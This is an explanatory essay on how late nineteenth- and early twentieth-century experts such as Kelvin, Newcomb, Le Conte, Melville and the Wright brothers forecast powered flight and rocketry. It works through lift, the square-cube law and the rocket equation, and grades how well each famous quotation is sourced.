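# How early twentieth-century experts forecast flight and spaceflight, and why they erred

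## What was known about flight and rockets when the forecasts were made?

The aeroplane and the large liquid-fuel rocket were both developed in the half-century before the end of the Second World War. The aeroplane first flew under power in 1903. The large liquid-fuel rocket followed in 1942 as a German weapon, and a Soviet rocket put the first satellite into orbit in 1957. While both machines were still unproven, many astronomers, engineers, inventors and popular writers recorded what they expected of them. Some based their forecasts on calculations, others on little more than conviction. People still quote these forecasts, mostly the sceptical ones, as examples of how badly experts can misjudge a new technology. Judging them fairly requires a few dates and some simple physics.

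### The dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1891–1896 | Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, makes about 2,000 glides; he crashes fatally on 9 August 1896 |
| 6 May 1896 | Samuel Langley, an astronomer at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, flies a steam-powered model with no one aboard |
| 17 December 1903 | Wilbur and Orville Wright make the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights, in North Carolina |
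| August–September 1908 | The Wrights fly before the public, Wilbur in France and Orville in Virginia |
| 16 March 1926 | Robert Goddard, an American physicist, launches the first liquid-fuel rocket |
| October 1942 | The German V-2 makes its first successful test flight |
| 4 October 1957 | The Soviet Union launches Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite |
| 20 July 1969 | Apollo 11 lands two astronauts on the Moon |

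Two of these events were not widely known at first, which matters when dating a sceptic's mistake. Newspapers ran only scattered stories about the flights of 1903, and few readers believed them, according to the NASA history *The Achievement of Flight*. Wilbur's flights near Le Mans, which began on 8 August 1908, ended most doubts, and Smithsonian magazine's *1908 The Year the Airplane Went Public* treats them as the proof of the brothers' claim. The V-2 was hidden for less time. Germany began firing it in combat in September 1944, nearly two years after the successful test, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Wernher von Braun's V-2 Rocket*.

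### Lift, drag and the weight of engines

Heavier-than-air flight is flight held up by air pushing on moving wings, as opposed to the light gas in a balloon or airship. The upward push is lift. By 1900 engineers had a usable formula for it, which NASA gives in the form the Wrights used:

lift = k × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

Here k, Smeaton's coefficient, is the force of the air, in pounds, on a flat plate of one square foot moving face-on at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient is the lift of a particular wing at a particular angle to the wind, divided by the force on a flat plate of the same area moving face-on at the same speed.

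Speed matters most because the force grows with its square, so doubling the speed quadruples the force. This rule dates from the seventeenth century. The Wrights' 1903 Flyer carried 1.47 pounds on each square foot of wing, according to *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications*, at an airspeed of about 31 miles per hour. At 62 miles per hour and the same tilt, each square foot would have carried nearly six pounds. A designer who needs more lift can therefore enlarge the wing or increase the speed.

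Experimenters knew the form of the lift equation much better than the numbers in it. Published values of k ran from 0.0027 to 0.005, and the Wrights started with 0.005 because Lilienthal had used it. Their own trials suggested 0.0033, very close to the modern value. They had designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including the pilot, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. Correcting k alone reduces the predicted lift to 165 pounds, and in practice the glider could barely lift its own weight of 100 pounds. Much of the remaining shortfall came from the lift coefficients. According to NASA, Lilienthal had measured his correctly, but on a short wing with an elliptical outline, and they did not apply to the Wrights' long rectangular wings. Anyone calculating in 1900 how large a wing a man would need had the same doubtful tables to work from.

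Drag, the air's resistance to forward motion, also grows with area and with the square of speed, as NASA's drag equation shows. The power needed to overcome drag is drag multiplied by speed, so pushing the same wing twice as fast at the same tilt takes eight times the power. Engines are heavy, so many flight forecasts depended on two figures, engine weight per horsepower and weight carried per horsepower. The second is the total weight, including the engine, that the machine keeps in the air for each horsepower it uses. If the two figures are close, too little weight is left for wings, fuel and pilot.

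In September 1901, Octave Chanute, a railway engineer who corresponded with nearly everyone then working on flight, introduced the lecture that became Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901). He told the audience that fifteen years earlier the lightest steam motor, the marine engine, had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, and a locomotive 200. By 1901 builders had reduced steam motors to 10 pounds per horsepower and gas engines to between 12½ and 15.

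The Flyer, by comparison, kept 62.5 pounds in the air per horsepower. *1903 Engine* lists its motor at 180 pounds and 12 horsepower, or 15 pounds per horsepower, so the engine made up about a quarter of the total weight. A marine engine of 1886 would have made up 96 per cent, leaving 2.5 pounds per horsepower for everything else. A doubter who did that sum in 1886 was right about the engines of the time, but could not have used it to predict how much lighter engines would be in 1901.

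Even with a light engine and a good wing, experimenters still had to keep the machine balanced and under control. They called this third difficulty equilibrium, and it worried the Wrights most. The pilot has to keep the centre of gravity in line with the centre of air pressure, which is simple in theory but hard in practice because, as Wright told the same audience, the centre of pressure moves with every gust and change of tilt. Lilienthal tried to keep the two aligned by swinging his body, and Wright estimated that Lilienthal's five years of gliding amounted to about five hours of actual practice. The lift formula did not help with balance. Many experimenters planned to get a machine flying in a straight line first and deal with control afterwards, which *The Achievement of Flight* counts among the main reasons they failed.

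### The square-cube law

If a shape is enlarged without other change, its area grows as the square of its length and its weight as the cube. A block made twice as long, wide and high has four times the surface and eight times the weight. Because a wing's lift depends on its area, this law seems to be a serious obstacle to large flying machines, and the American astronomer Simon Newcomb based a well-known argument against them on it.

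The law's consequences depend on what the designer holds fixed. The English engineer F. W. Lanchester, writing in 1916, kept the speed and the load on each square foot of wing constant. Offermann (1928) explains in *The Cells of Giant Airplanes* that doubling the span then gives the wings four times the area and lets them carry four times the load, but makes them eight times as heavy, so their share of the total weight doubles. Further doublings eventually leave no capacity for cargo. Offermann reproduces a table by the German designer Adolf Rohrbach, who allowed for some savings in structure and still found the useful load falling from 28 per cent of the weight of a two-tonne aeroplane to 2 per cent at sixteen tonnes and below zero at thirty-two.

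In *On Being the Right Size*, a 1920s essay that *Cabinet* magazine reprinted in 2007, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane let the speed rise instead. He takes an aeroplane and makes it four times as long in the same shape. It now weighs 64 times as much but has only 16 times the wing area, so each square foot must carry four times the load and the plane must fly twice as fast. Moving 64 times the weight at twice the speed takes 128 times the horsepower, so each horsepower carries half as much weight as before.

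Both calculations are sound, but airliners of several hundred tonnes can fly because nobody builds a large aeroplane by simply enlarging a small one. Offermann lists several reasons why the weight need not rise as fast as the calculations imply. Large engines weigh less per horsepower than small ones. Many parts of a small aeroplane are stronger than the whole machine requires, because they have to survive local knocks and strains, so they need not grow in proportion. Rohrbach's own remedy was to put more weight on each square foot of wing and fly faster, which required a faster landing and a longer field. This allowed his sixteen-tonne aeroplane to keep a useful load of 13 per cent. The law also doesn't set a particular size limit. To calculate one, a forecaster has to supply weights for the wings, the engine and the load, and these can be wrong even when the geometry is right.

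### Thrust, mass ratio and staging

A rocket moves by reaction. It pushes gas out behind it, and the gas pushes it forward with equal force, much as a gun recoils when it fires. A rocket does not need air to push against, though much of the public in the 1920s and 1930s believed it did, according to Winter (1983), in *Prelude to the Space Age*, a history of the amateur rocket societies.

NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* derives the speed a rocket can reach from the same principle. Suppose a rocket throws out a small puff of gas. Its gain in speed is the speed of the gas multiplied by the mass of the puff and divided by the mass of the rocket. As the fuel burns the rocket gets lighter, so each pound of gas adds more speed than the pound before it. Adding up all the gains, from full tanks to empty ones, gives the rocket equation:

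change of speed = exhaust velocity × ln(mass ratio)

Exhaust velocity is the speed at which the rocket throws out its burnt gas. The mass ratio is the rocket's weight when fuelled divided by its weight when the fuel is spent. Ln is the natural logarithm, which grows slowly (ln 10 is about 2.3 and ln 100 is about 4.6).

A rocket with an exhaust velocity of 2 kilometres per second and a mass ratio of 10 gains 4.6 kilometres per second. To double that gain with the same fuel, the builder needs a mass ratio of 100, which means 99 pounds of propellant for every pound of tank, engine and cargo together. Doubling the exhaust velocity also doubles the gain and leaves the mass ratio at 10. Liquid fuels therefore mattered so much because they hold more energy than gunpowder and can produce a faster exhaust. This form of the equation ignores air resistance and gravity. For a rocket climbing straight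 up, gravity reduces the gain by roughly ten metres per second for each second that the engine burns.

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 8 kilometres per second. Escape velocity, the speed an object needs to coast away from the Earth and never fall back, is about 11 kilometres per second. Reaching it with an exhaust velocity of 2 kilometres per second requires a mass ratio of roughly 245. At 3.4 kilometres per second, about the figure NASA assumes for an engine burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen, the ratio drops to 25. For low orbit, NASA calculates a ratio of 10, which means that propellant makes up 90 per cent of the rocket's mass at launch. The cargo makes up about 1 per cent. Much of the dispute over whether rockets could reach space was about which exhaust velocity and mass ratio a builder could expect to achieve.

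Staging eases the problem by shedding weight. As the propellant burns off, the engine is increasingly pushing nearly empty tank, and most launchers drop part of it on the way up, as NASA's *Booster Staging Interactive* describes. Suppose a small rocket rides on a larger one and each has a mass ratio of 5, counting the fuelled upper rocket as cargo for the lower. With an exhaust speed of 2 kilometres per second, each stage adds 3.2 kilometres per second, for a total of 6.4. A single rocket would need a mass ratio of 25 to reach the same speed. Infoplease's *rocket, in aeronautics* states that no single-stage rocket can reach orbit, but NASA's numbers suggest only that a single stage would have very little weight to spare for cargo. The V-2, which had one stage, reached 3,500 miles per hour, about a fifth of orbital speed.

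Little of this physics was new even in 1900. According to the foreword to Winter's book, the British rocket engineer A. V. Cleaver once remarked that scientists by then had about 90 per cent of the science needed to go to the Moon. They lacked the engineering, and informed people could disagree widely about how it would develop.

### Whether, when and what for

A feasibility forecast is a claim about whether a machine can be built at all, a date forecast is about when it will first work, and a use forecast is about what it will be good for, at what scale and cost. A person can easily be right about one and wrong about another.

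Sir George Cayley was the English landowner who first worked out the layout of the modern aeroplane. In an 1809 paper, reprinted in *The Achievement of Flight*, he was confident that flying would "soon be brought home to man's general convenience" and would carry families and their goods at 20 to 100 miles per hour. He was right that flight was feasible and broadly right about its use, but his date was about a century too early.

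That error began with a report Cayley had read that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had raised himself into the air by muscle power. Cayley took the report as proof that a man's strength could lift a man's weight. A one-horsepower steam engine did the work of six men and, by Cayley's estimate, weighed about as much as one, so he reasoned that it could lift itself and five men, or the weight of six men in all. The Flyer lifted only 62.5 pounds per horsepower, less than half the weight of one man. Cayley's engine, with coal and water for an hour, came to 163 pounds, so at the Flyer's ratio it could not have lifted even itself.

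In 1901, Chanute saw "some hope" that people would eventually fly "for some limited purposes at least", because engines had become so much lighter. He was right that flight was feasible, but he was vague about when it would happen and greatly underestimated its uses.

The split is common because the three claims rest on different evidence. Feasibility is mostly a matter of physics, but it is harder to show that a machine is impossible than that it is possible, because one workable design proves it possible, while an impossibility argument must rule out every design, including those nobody has thought of yet. Dates depend on how fast engines improve, who is working on the problem and who is paying, none of which appears in the equations of lift or thrust. Use depends on how far the machine improves after it first works, and on what ships, railways and guns can already do more cheaply. Among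 the scientists of the 1920s and 1930s whom Winter describes, some thought spaceflight would have to wait for another century, while others saw no future in chemical rockets and hoped for atomic energy instead. The first opinion is a forecast about dates and the second is about the feasibility of one kind of engine, so different facts would prove each wrong.

Judging a date forecast also requires agreeing on which event fulfils it. The Flyer never stayed up for as long as a minute and did not fly again after 17 December 1903. By late 1905 the Wrights were circling a field for more than half an hour at a time. A forecast of a practical flying machine by 1904 was correct only if the 1903 flights count as practical. Rocket forecasts can be judged against events even further apart, since the V-2, Sputnik and Apollo 11 span twenty-seven years.

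## Which of the famous wrong predictions were really made?

Judging a forecast also requires knowing what the forecaster said. Most readers find the best-known predictions about flight in lists of bad predictions, which give a name and perhaps a year but cite no document. Some of these predictions come from a letter or a newspaper page that anyone can still read. Others have no traceable source, or began as milder statements that people exaggerated as they retold them.

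### Kelvin's letter and interview

Lists of famous wrong predictions nearly always include William Thomson, Lord Kelvin, one of the most eminent physicists of the nineteenth century. The only thing he certainly wrote about flight is a three-sentence letter.

Captain B. F. S. Baden-Powell, a British army officer, was then trying to revive the Aeronautical Society, which had dwindled to three members, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston radio series. He built kites that could lift a person. The first well-authenticated ascent took place at Pirbright Camp on 27 June 1894, according to the society's journal, as quoted by Archives Hub, a catalogue of British archives. Baden-Powell invited Kelvin to join the society, and on 8 December 1896 Kelvin, aged 72, declined. Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* prints the reply in full. Kelvin wrote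 that the kites had interested him greatly, but that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and did not expect good results from any of the trials he had heard of.

Kelvin's letter is genuine, and an image of the handwritten original is online. But he was privately declining a membership, and he gave no reason for his view and no figures for weight or power. He wrote that he had no faith in flying machines, but he did not argue that one could never be built. Part of the letter also applies only to the experiments of the time. Langley's steam model had flown in May 1896 and Lilienthal had died that August, though the letter doesn't show which trials Kelvin had in mind.

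Kelvin went further in public six years later. He was visiting America in April 1902, and The Spectator (1902) reported his reception by New York's scientific societies on the 22nd. On 26 April the *Newark Advocate*, an Ohio newspaper, printed an interview with him. Collier reads out the questions and answers in *physicists don't know how planes work*, a video essay on why Kelvin was so sure. The reporter first asked whether an airship could be guided across the Atlantic. Kelvin thought it impossible, because no motive power could drive a balloon through the air, and he considered the aeroplane no more practicable. The reporter then asked whether people would ever be able to navigate the air "in a commercial way". Kelvin thought not, and added, "No balloon and no aeroplane will ever be practically successful." When the reporter asked whether there was any hope at all, Kelvin said the same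 of gliding machines.

Kelvin gave no reason for his view of the aeroplane. His only reason was about balloons, and it was already out of date. As Collier notes, the first Zeppelin, a balloon with engines and steering, had appeared in 1900.

Kelvin was asked about commerce and answered about practical success, so his statement was largely a forecast about use. His critics note that the Wrights flew 600 days after the interview, but a flight of less than a minute over a beach did not refute that forecast. A better refutation is the flight that Collier counts as the first commercial one, a 21-mile trip from St. Petersburg, Florida, to Tampa on 1 January 1914. Kelvin had said "ever", so he was still wrong. He died in December 1907, before either brother had flown in public.

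Collier suggests that Kelvin was so confident because he had heard too many promises. Cayley had flown a glider with a person aboard in the 1850s, and for the next fifty years enthusiasts kept announcing that practical flight was close. People who have heard for decades that fusion power is ten years away tend to react the same way. This is a guess, since Kelvin did not give this reason in the letter or the interview. If Collier is right, Kelvin had a decent reason to distrust anyone promising flight by 1904, but it was a poor reason to rule out flight for good.

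### The sentence Kelvin probably never said

The line most people know, "Heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible," is blunter. Futility Closet's *Three Strikes* (2007) dates it to 1895 and identifies Kelvin as president of the Royal Society. MacTutor, the history of mathematics site at the University of St Andrews, lists it under "Speaking in 1895", directly above the genuine line from the letter to Baden-Powell. Neither gives an audience or a place. Today in Science History calls it a misquotation with no known authentic source, though consistent with the doubts Kelvin did express.

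Other entries in Futility Closet's list give reason to doubt it. One has Kelvin calling X-rays a hoax in 1883, twelve years before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them. Kelvin did suspect a hoax when he first read the newspaper reports, but after seeing Röntgen's paper he sent warm congratulations in January 1896. Another entry has him dismissing radio in 1897. But The Spectator reported that in the New York speech of April 1902 he expected wireless telegraphy across the oceans to succeed shortly, though he may have changed his mind by then.

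The list ends with Kelvin's supposed remark to the British Association in 1900 that physics had nothing new left to discover. There is no evidence that he said this. It may be a muddled memory of his Royal Institution lecture of 27 April that year on two "clouds", or unsolved problems, in physics. In *Kelvin clouds*, Passon found thirteen quotations from that lecture in textbooks and popular science, all inaccurate in some way.

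Kelvin may have spoken the blunt sentence in a conversation that nobody recorded, but most likely someone condensed his real opinion and a later compiler added a date. Calling flying machines impossible is also a different kind of claim from having no faith in them, a doubt that seeing one fly could remove. A claim of impossibility requires an argument that they cannot work, and no text shows Kelvin making one. Simon Newcomb did publish such arguments, so his essays are a much better test of expert reasoning than anything Kelvin left.

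### One million to ten million years

On 7 October 1903 Langley's full-size flying machine, with his assistant Charles Manly aboard, fell into the Potomac on launch. Two days later an unsigned *New York Times* editorial, *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*, suggested that a working machine might take "from one million to ten million years" to develop. The Wright brothers made their first powered flight sixty-nine days after the editorial appeared.

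This prediction is real, and the whole text survives. Much of it is mockery, including a joke about Manly's cork jacket, but it also contains two arguments. The first is about workmanship. The writer conceded that Langley's equations were probably correct and that the machine ought to fly about as well as a hawk. But wood, iron and canvas never quite match a calculation, and the writer thought a flying machine could tolerate much less error than other machines. That was a reasonable worry in 1903, but it is a reason to build and test more carefully and has no bearing on how many years the work will take.

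The famous figure comes from the second argument, which is about evolution:

1. A bird that flies well is the product of many generations. The writer supposed a thousand years for a bird that began with rudimentary wings, and ten thousand for one that began with none.
2. A bird helps the process along, because it wants to fly and keeps trying. A machine is passive matter and makes no effort.
3. A machine should therefore take much longer than a bird, even with mathematicians and mechanics working on it continuously.

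The writer multiplied the two figures for birds by a thousand to get the figures for the machine, so a thousand years became one million and ten thousand became ten million. The writer gave no justification for that multiplier. The writer also invented the starting figures ("say, a thousand years"), which were far too low because birds took millions of years to evolve. With a realistic starting figure, the same method would have put the first aeroplane billions of years away.

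The argument goes wrong at the second step. With an aeroplane, the builders make the effort, and they can do things that natural selection cannot. They can change a whole wing between trials, copy a good idea from a stranger, or abandon a bad one in an afternoon. The writer credited the bird with effort but gave almost no weight to the engineers' effort.

It is hard to tell how seriously the writer meant the figure of ten million years. The writer introduces it only with "it might be assumed", and adds sarcastically that someone must meanwhile overcome such "little drawbacks" as the relation between the weight and the strength of materials. Few readers can have taken the figure as an estimate. The dismissive attitude behind it was serious enough, though, since the editorial ends by suggesting that the effort could go to something more profitable.

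Later writers have dropped the original's qualifications. The headline of IFLScience's *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years* turns a mocking range of years into a flat prediction, although the article quotes the original passage and explains the reasoning. Pessimists Archive's *When the Wright Brothers Proved the NYtimes Wrong* is fairer to the newspaper and agrees that Langley's machine was a fiasco. It adds that the machine barely flew even after the aviator Glenn Curtiss redesigned it years later. The newspaper's writer was therefore right about Langley's machine but wrong to extend that verdict to every other design.

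The editorial is also weak evidence of what experts believed. No engineer or scientist signed it, and it contains no calculation of lift, weight or power. It shows what an educated journalist could get away with printing about flight in 1903. The newspaper's better-known attack on Goddard in 1920 is similar evidence about rockets.

### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright is the most interesting of the pessimists, because nobody in 1901 knew more about flight. That July the brothers took a glider with more than 300 square feet of wing to North Carolina. It was the largest anyone had tried to fly. On 8 August it covered 389 feet, the best glide of the season. But it produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, and it sometimes swung the opposite way when Wilbur tried to turn. One crash threw him into the elevator, the control surface at the front, and split his forehead.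 They left for home on 22 August.

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that flight was a long way off. No record of his words from that year has been found, and the brothers' later accounts differ on how many years he said it would take.

| Version | Whose account | Earliest date it allows for flight |
|---|---|---|
| Not for fifty years | Wilbur, in a speech in Paris, November 1908 | 1951 |
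| Not within our lifetime | Wilbur, in an undated account written by 1912, when he died | Roughly the 1940s |
| Not within a thousand years | Orville, recalling the remark later | 2901 |

Wilbur Wright's prediction that human flight was far off survives in three versions. At the height of his fame, he told the Aéro-Club de France that in 1901 he had said to his brother that men would not fly for fifty years, and joked that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* compares the other two versions. In Wilbur's written account, he and Orville considered their experiments a failure after looking at the time and money they had spent and the distance still to go. He then predicted that "men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". Orville remembered this as "Not within a thousand years would man ever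 fly!" *Not within a Thousand Years* says such phrases grow over the years, like the fish that got away.

Wilbur's two versions amount to nearly the same forecast. He was 34 in August 1901 and Orville had just turned 30, so fifty years would have taken them into their eighties, about as long as either could hope to live. Orville's figure of a thousand years is twenty times larger and changes the meaning. In Wilbur's account, he was confident that men would eventually fly and pessimistic only about the date. "Not within a thousand years" sounds like someone who has given up on the idea.

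The smaller number is more trustworthy. Wilbur, who made the forecast, gave that number himself in a speech seven years later, and his other account agrees with it. But he was joking at his own expense after succeeding, and a gloomier forecast made a better joke. The one family letter that bears on the homecoming does not help much. In it, the brothers' sister Katharine told their father that they had little to say about flying and talked only about how disagreeable Edward Huffaker, a companion at their camp, had been.

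Whichever version is right, Wilbur misread good evidence. Octave Chanute, who had been at the camp, assured the brothers that their results were better than anyone's before, but Wilbur was comparing the glider's performance with his own calculations. Much of the gap came from the accepted value of Smeaton's coefficient, which was far too high. Wilbur mistook an error in the data for a measure of how hard flight was, and correcting the data took far less than fifty years. His pessimism didn't last either, and in September he explained to an audience of engineers what the trials had taught him.

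### Foch and the toys

Ferdinand Foch, the French general who commanded the Allied armies in 1918, supposedly dismissed aeroplanes as interesting toys with no military value. This is the only forecast here that is purely about use, and it is the hardest to trace. Quotewise, an online collection, gives the sentence in English and French but lists no date, occasion or document for either version. Without a source, the French could just as easily be a translation of the English as the original.

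QuoteProject, another collection, attributes nearly the opposite view to him. In it, Foch complains that soldiers always expect the next war to resemble the last, and calls the potential of large-scale air attack "almost incalculable". That remark has no source either. Foch could have said both, since he might have held one view before the First World War and another after it. But anyone who accepts the first remark because a quotation site lists it has no grounds for rejecting the second.

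Foch is credited with other doubtful sayings, including the famous description of the peace of 1919 as an armistice for twenty years. Strange History (2016) traced that line to a memoir that the politician Paul Reynaud published in 1963, long after Foch's death, and a reader later found the words in a history by Winston Churchill. The blog concludes that the line captures what Foch thought, though perhaps not what he said. The toys remark has less support, because no one has produced a memoir or a witness for it.

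Douglas Haig, later the British commander on the Western Front, is similarly said to have told officers at the Staff College in the summer of 1914 that only cavalry, and never aeroplanes, could do useful reconnaissance. Great Aviation Quotes gives more detail for Haig than the other collections give for Foch, citing a 2000 article by the US Air Force historian Richard Hallion. But it also notes that in 2007 another historian, Andrew Whitmarsh, called the original source unclear. The exact place and season can make the quotation look well documented, even though the collection traces it only to a secondary work.

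The missing date also means that we can't judge Foch's remark, if he made it, as a forecast. In 1905 the best aeroplane in the world could circle a field for about half an hour, and a general who called it a toy would have had a point. In 1914 the same remark would have been a serious misjudgement.

### How good each source is

The grades in the table show how well the wording of each quotation is sourced, not whether the forecast was right. A quotation is documented if the speaker's own text survives or a newspaper printed the words at the time. It is paraphrased if someone has reworded a document that does exist, and recalled later if it comes from memory. It is unsupported if nobody has produced an original source.

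Two of the grades are judgement calls. Kelvin's interview counts as documented, but a reporter wrote down his answers, so their exact wording is less certain than the letter's. The blunt Kelvin sentence could pass as a paraphrase of his real views, but it gets the lower grade because compilers present it as something he said in 1895, a year before the letter, and nobody has found such a statement.

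| Quotation | Earliest source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Kelvin: not the smallest molecule of faith | His letter to Baden-Powell, 8 December 1896 | Documented |
| Kelvin: no aeroplane will ever be practically successful | Newspaper interview, 26 April 1902 | Documented |
| Kelvin: heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible | None known | Unsupported |
| *New York Times*: one million to ten million years | Editorial, 9 October 1903 | Documented |
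| *New York Times*: machines won't fly for a million years | Later retellings of the editorial | Paraphrased |
| Wilbur Wright: not for fifty years | His Paris speech, November 1908 | Recalled later |
| Wilbur Wright: not within our lifetime | His own account, by 1912 | Recalled later |
| Wilbur Wright: not within a thousand years | Orville's recollection | Recalled later, by someone else |
| Foch: interesting toys, no military value | None known | Unsupported |
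| Haig: only cavalry can do reconnaissance | Secondary works; original unclear | Unsupported |

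## Why did Newcomb, Le Conte and Melville think a man-carrying aeroplane could not be built?

Kelvin never explained his doubts about the aeroplane, but three eminent Americans explained theirs in print. Joseph Le Conte was a geologist at the University of California who also wrote on animal physiology. Rear Admiral George Melville was chief engineer of the US Navy. Simon Newcomb, the best-known American astronomer of his day, argued at the greatest length. All three knew that small things could fly, but doubted that anyone could build a machine that would fly with a person aboard.

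### Le Conte and the heaviest birds

In *The Problem of a Flying Machine* (*Popular Science Monthly*, November 1888), Le Conte based his argument on birds. The heaviest birds that can fly weigh about fifty pounds. A bird's body gets more work out of its food than any engine gets out of its fuel, and nature has improved it over ages. Le Conte reasoned that if birds heavier than fifty pounds cannot fly, a less efficient machine could not weigh much more and still fly. But a machine with its engine, fuel and operator would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds, so he concluded that a machine able to raise, support and propel itself was physically impossible.

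The argument from birds is stronger than it may sound. Many separate lines of birds have grown large, and the largest, such as the ostrich, can no longer fly. A physical limit is a more likely explanation than coincidence for so many lines losing flight at roughly the same weight, and the square-cube law implies such a limit.

Le Conte was wrong to compare birds and engines by efficiency, which is the work they get from a pound of food or fuel. Staying in the air depends on the power a flyer gets from each pound of its own weight, and an engine can waste most of its fuel and still produce a lot of power for its weight. Unlike a machine, a bird also has to grow from an egg, take off with the muscles it cruises on, and fly without a propeller. Fifty pounds is not a firm limit even for animals. Most recent weight estimates for *Quetzalcoatlus*, an extinct flying reptile named in 1975, are above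 400 pounds.

Le Conte withdrew part of the argument in 1894, before anyone had flown under power, because Langley's experiments had changed his mind. Langley had whirled flat plates through the air on a long rotating arm and measured the power it took to hold them up. He reported in 1891 that one horsepower could support as much as 200 pounds. At that rate a 400-pound machine needs two horsepower, and even a marine engine of the 1880s, at 60 pounds per horsepower, would have weighed 120 pounds.

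Langley's figure was too optimistic for a real machine because it left out the drag of the body, struts and wires. If the machine had needed as much power per pound as the Wright Flyer, a marine engine would have taken up nearly all of the 400 pounds. So Le Conte was right that nobody could have built the machine with the ordinary engines of 1888, but he was wrong to treat the bird as the limit for all later engines too.

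### Melville's engineering and commercial case

Melville knew engines better than either of the others. He held his post for sixteen years and oversaw over a million horsepower of machinery for more than 150 naval vessels, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Rear Admiral George Wallace Melville* (1948). He published his article on flight in the North American Review in 1901.

Futility Closet's *Unquote* (2012) prints two sentences from it, and Melville is more careful in both than his reputation suggests. In the first, he set aside "the proven impossible" and then called flight the best example of speculation carried "to the verge of the chimerical", so he did not count flight among the things proved impossible. In the second, he wrote that "so far as the hope of a commercial solution" went, people were no nearer to flying than when they first dreamed of it. An online article about the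 editorial *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* says Melville called flying machines "wholly unwarranted", but in the sentence as writers usually quote it, he applied those words to confident prophecies of success.

Melville based his case on the record of inventors who had put enormous effort into flight for centuries with almost no success. As a naval engineer, he was also responsible for machinery that had to run every day, in bad weather, with a crew depending on it, and no aircraft in 1901 came close to that standard. He judged submarines the same way. Marine Review's *Rear Admiral Melville on Submarine Boats* quotes him as saying that most naval experts saw nothing in the boats' demonstrated capabilities to justify using them widely, though he allowed that they might become reliable in time. By the spring of 1917, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than Britain could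 replace them.

Demonstrated performance is a good test for a navy deciding what to buy this year, but a poor guide to what engineers are about to achieve, because it does not count partial progress. By 1901 Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides, Langley's steam model had flown, and engines had become several times lighter. None of this had any commercial value, so Melville's measure showed no progress since antiquity and would have shown none until flight became commercially useful.

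### What Newcomb claimed, and the limits he set

Newcomb's first essay, *Is the Airship Coming?*, appeared in McClure's Magazine in September 1901. Four years earlier, in the same magazine, Langley had announced "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight" (reprinted in Library of America, 2013), referring to his unmanned steam model. Newcomb in effect answered that a small machine proves little about a large one.

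He returned to the subject in *The Outlook for the Flying-Machine*, which The Independent published on 22 October 1903, two weeks after Langley's full-size machine fell into the Potomac. In 1906 he combined material from both essays in a book, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields of Popular Science*. The book contains his most quoted sentence, in which he judged the case against flight to be as complete as the demonstration of any physical fact can be.

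Newcomb ruled out only a practicable machine made from "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force", in which people would fly "long distances". He gave no figure for a long distance, so a hop of a few hundred feet would not have refuted him. He thought flight might become possible with a material a hundred times as strong as steel and some new force to make use of it, or with a way of reversing gravity. He also thought the twentieth century might reveal forces that could carry people between continents faster than any bird. Radium, which gives off heat continuously, had recently astonished physicists, and he wrote that only "a bold prophet" would set limits to discovery.

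Newcomb was more hesitant in the 1903 magazine version of his essay, which Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* excerpts, than in the 1906 reprint. After comparing flight with the insoluble problems of geometry, he wrote in 1903, "I do not claim that this is a necessary conclusion from any past experience." The reprint omits that sentence and changes "I do think" to "It is quite clear to me" in his claim that success must await a different kind of progress. He called new forces that would let people fly between continents "quite likely" in 1903 but only "not impossible" in 1906. Newcomb wrote in the book's preface that he had brought the essays up to date, but this one does not mention the Wrights, who had by then made a flight of more than half an hour. The omission was ordinary, since few people believed the reports, but his increased certainty is harder to excuse.

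Today in Science History also lists a blunter quotation, that flight by heavier-than-air machines is "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", but finds no source for it. The quotation leaves out all of Newcomb's conditions.

### The square-cube law, worked through

Newcomb thought the most fundamental difficulty was that a flying machine's weight grows faster than its wing area as it gets larger. He imagined an inventor who builds a machine small enough to fit in a watch-case and able to carry a button, then builds another twice as large in every dimension. Theiunderlying second machine weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so it can support only four times the total weight, including its load. After a few more doublings, the machine cannot lift itself. Newcomb had predicted in 1901 that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker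 and would carry nothing heavier than an insect.

The geometry is correct, but quadrupling the wing area quadruples the weight it can support only if the speed stays the same, and Newcomb never stated that assumption. He knew that lift depends on speed. A few pages earlier in the same essay, he had explained that a plane at any given tilt will support any required weight if it moves fast enough.

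Letting the speed rise, as Haldane later did, changes the result. The doubled machine has twice the load on each square foot of wing, so it must fly √2 times as fast, or about 1.41 times. At the same tilt, drag stays in proportion to weight and is eight times what it was, so the power needed is 8 × 1.41, or about 11.3 times as great. The same steps work for any enlargement:

| Quantity | Every length doubled | Every length multiplied by n |
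|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 times | n³ |
| Wing area | 4 times | n² |
| Load on each square foot | 2 times | n |
| Speed needed | 1.41 times | √n |
| Power needed | 11.3 times | n³ × √n |
| Power needed per pound of weight | 1.41 times | √n |

The last row shows how size limits a machine. A machine doubled in every dimension can still fly, but it needs 41 per cent more power per pound. If the engine made up 24 per cent of the small machine's weight, as it did in the Flyer, it makes up 34 per cent of the doubled one's. As the machine grows, the engine eventually takes up all the weight left over after the wings, fuel and pilot, and the machine cannot be made any larger.

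That limit depends on the engine's weight per horsepower. The engine's share of the total weight grows only as the square root of the machine's length, so halving the weight per horsepower allows a machine four times as long. Anyone could measure this figure by weighing an engine and testing its output, and it had been falling for years. Newcomb wrote in 1901 that the conditions of flight could be "made the subject of exact investigation", but he did not carry out that investigation, and neither of his essays gives an engine's weight or power.

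He was pessimistic in his writing about engines. He thought that doubling an engine's size would give more than four times the power but less than eight, making a large engine heavier per horsepower than a small one. Offermann later noted that builders found the opposite.

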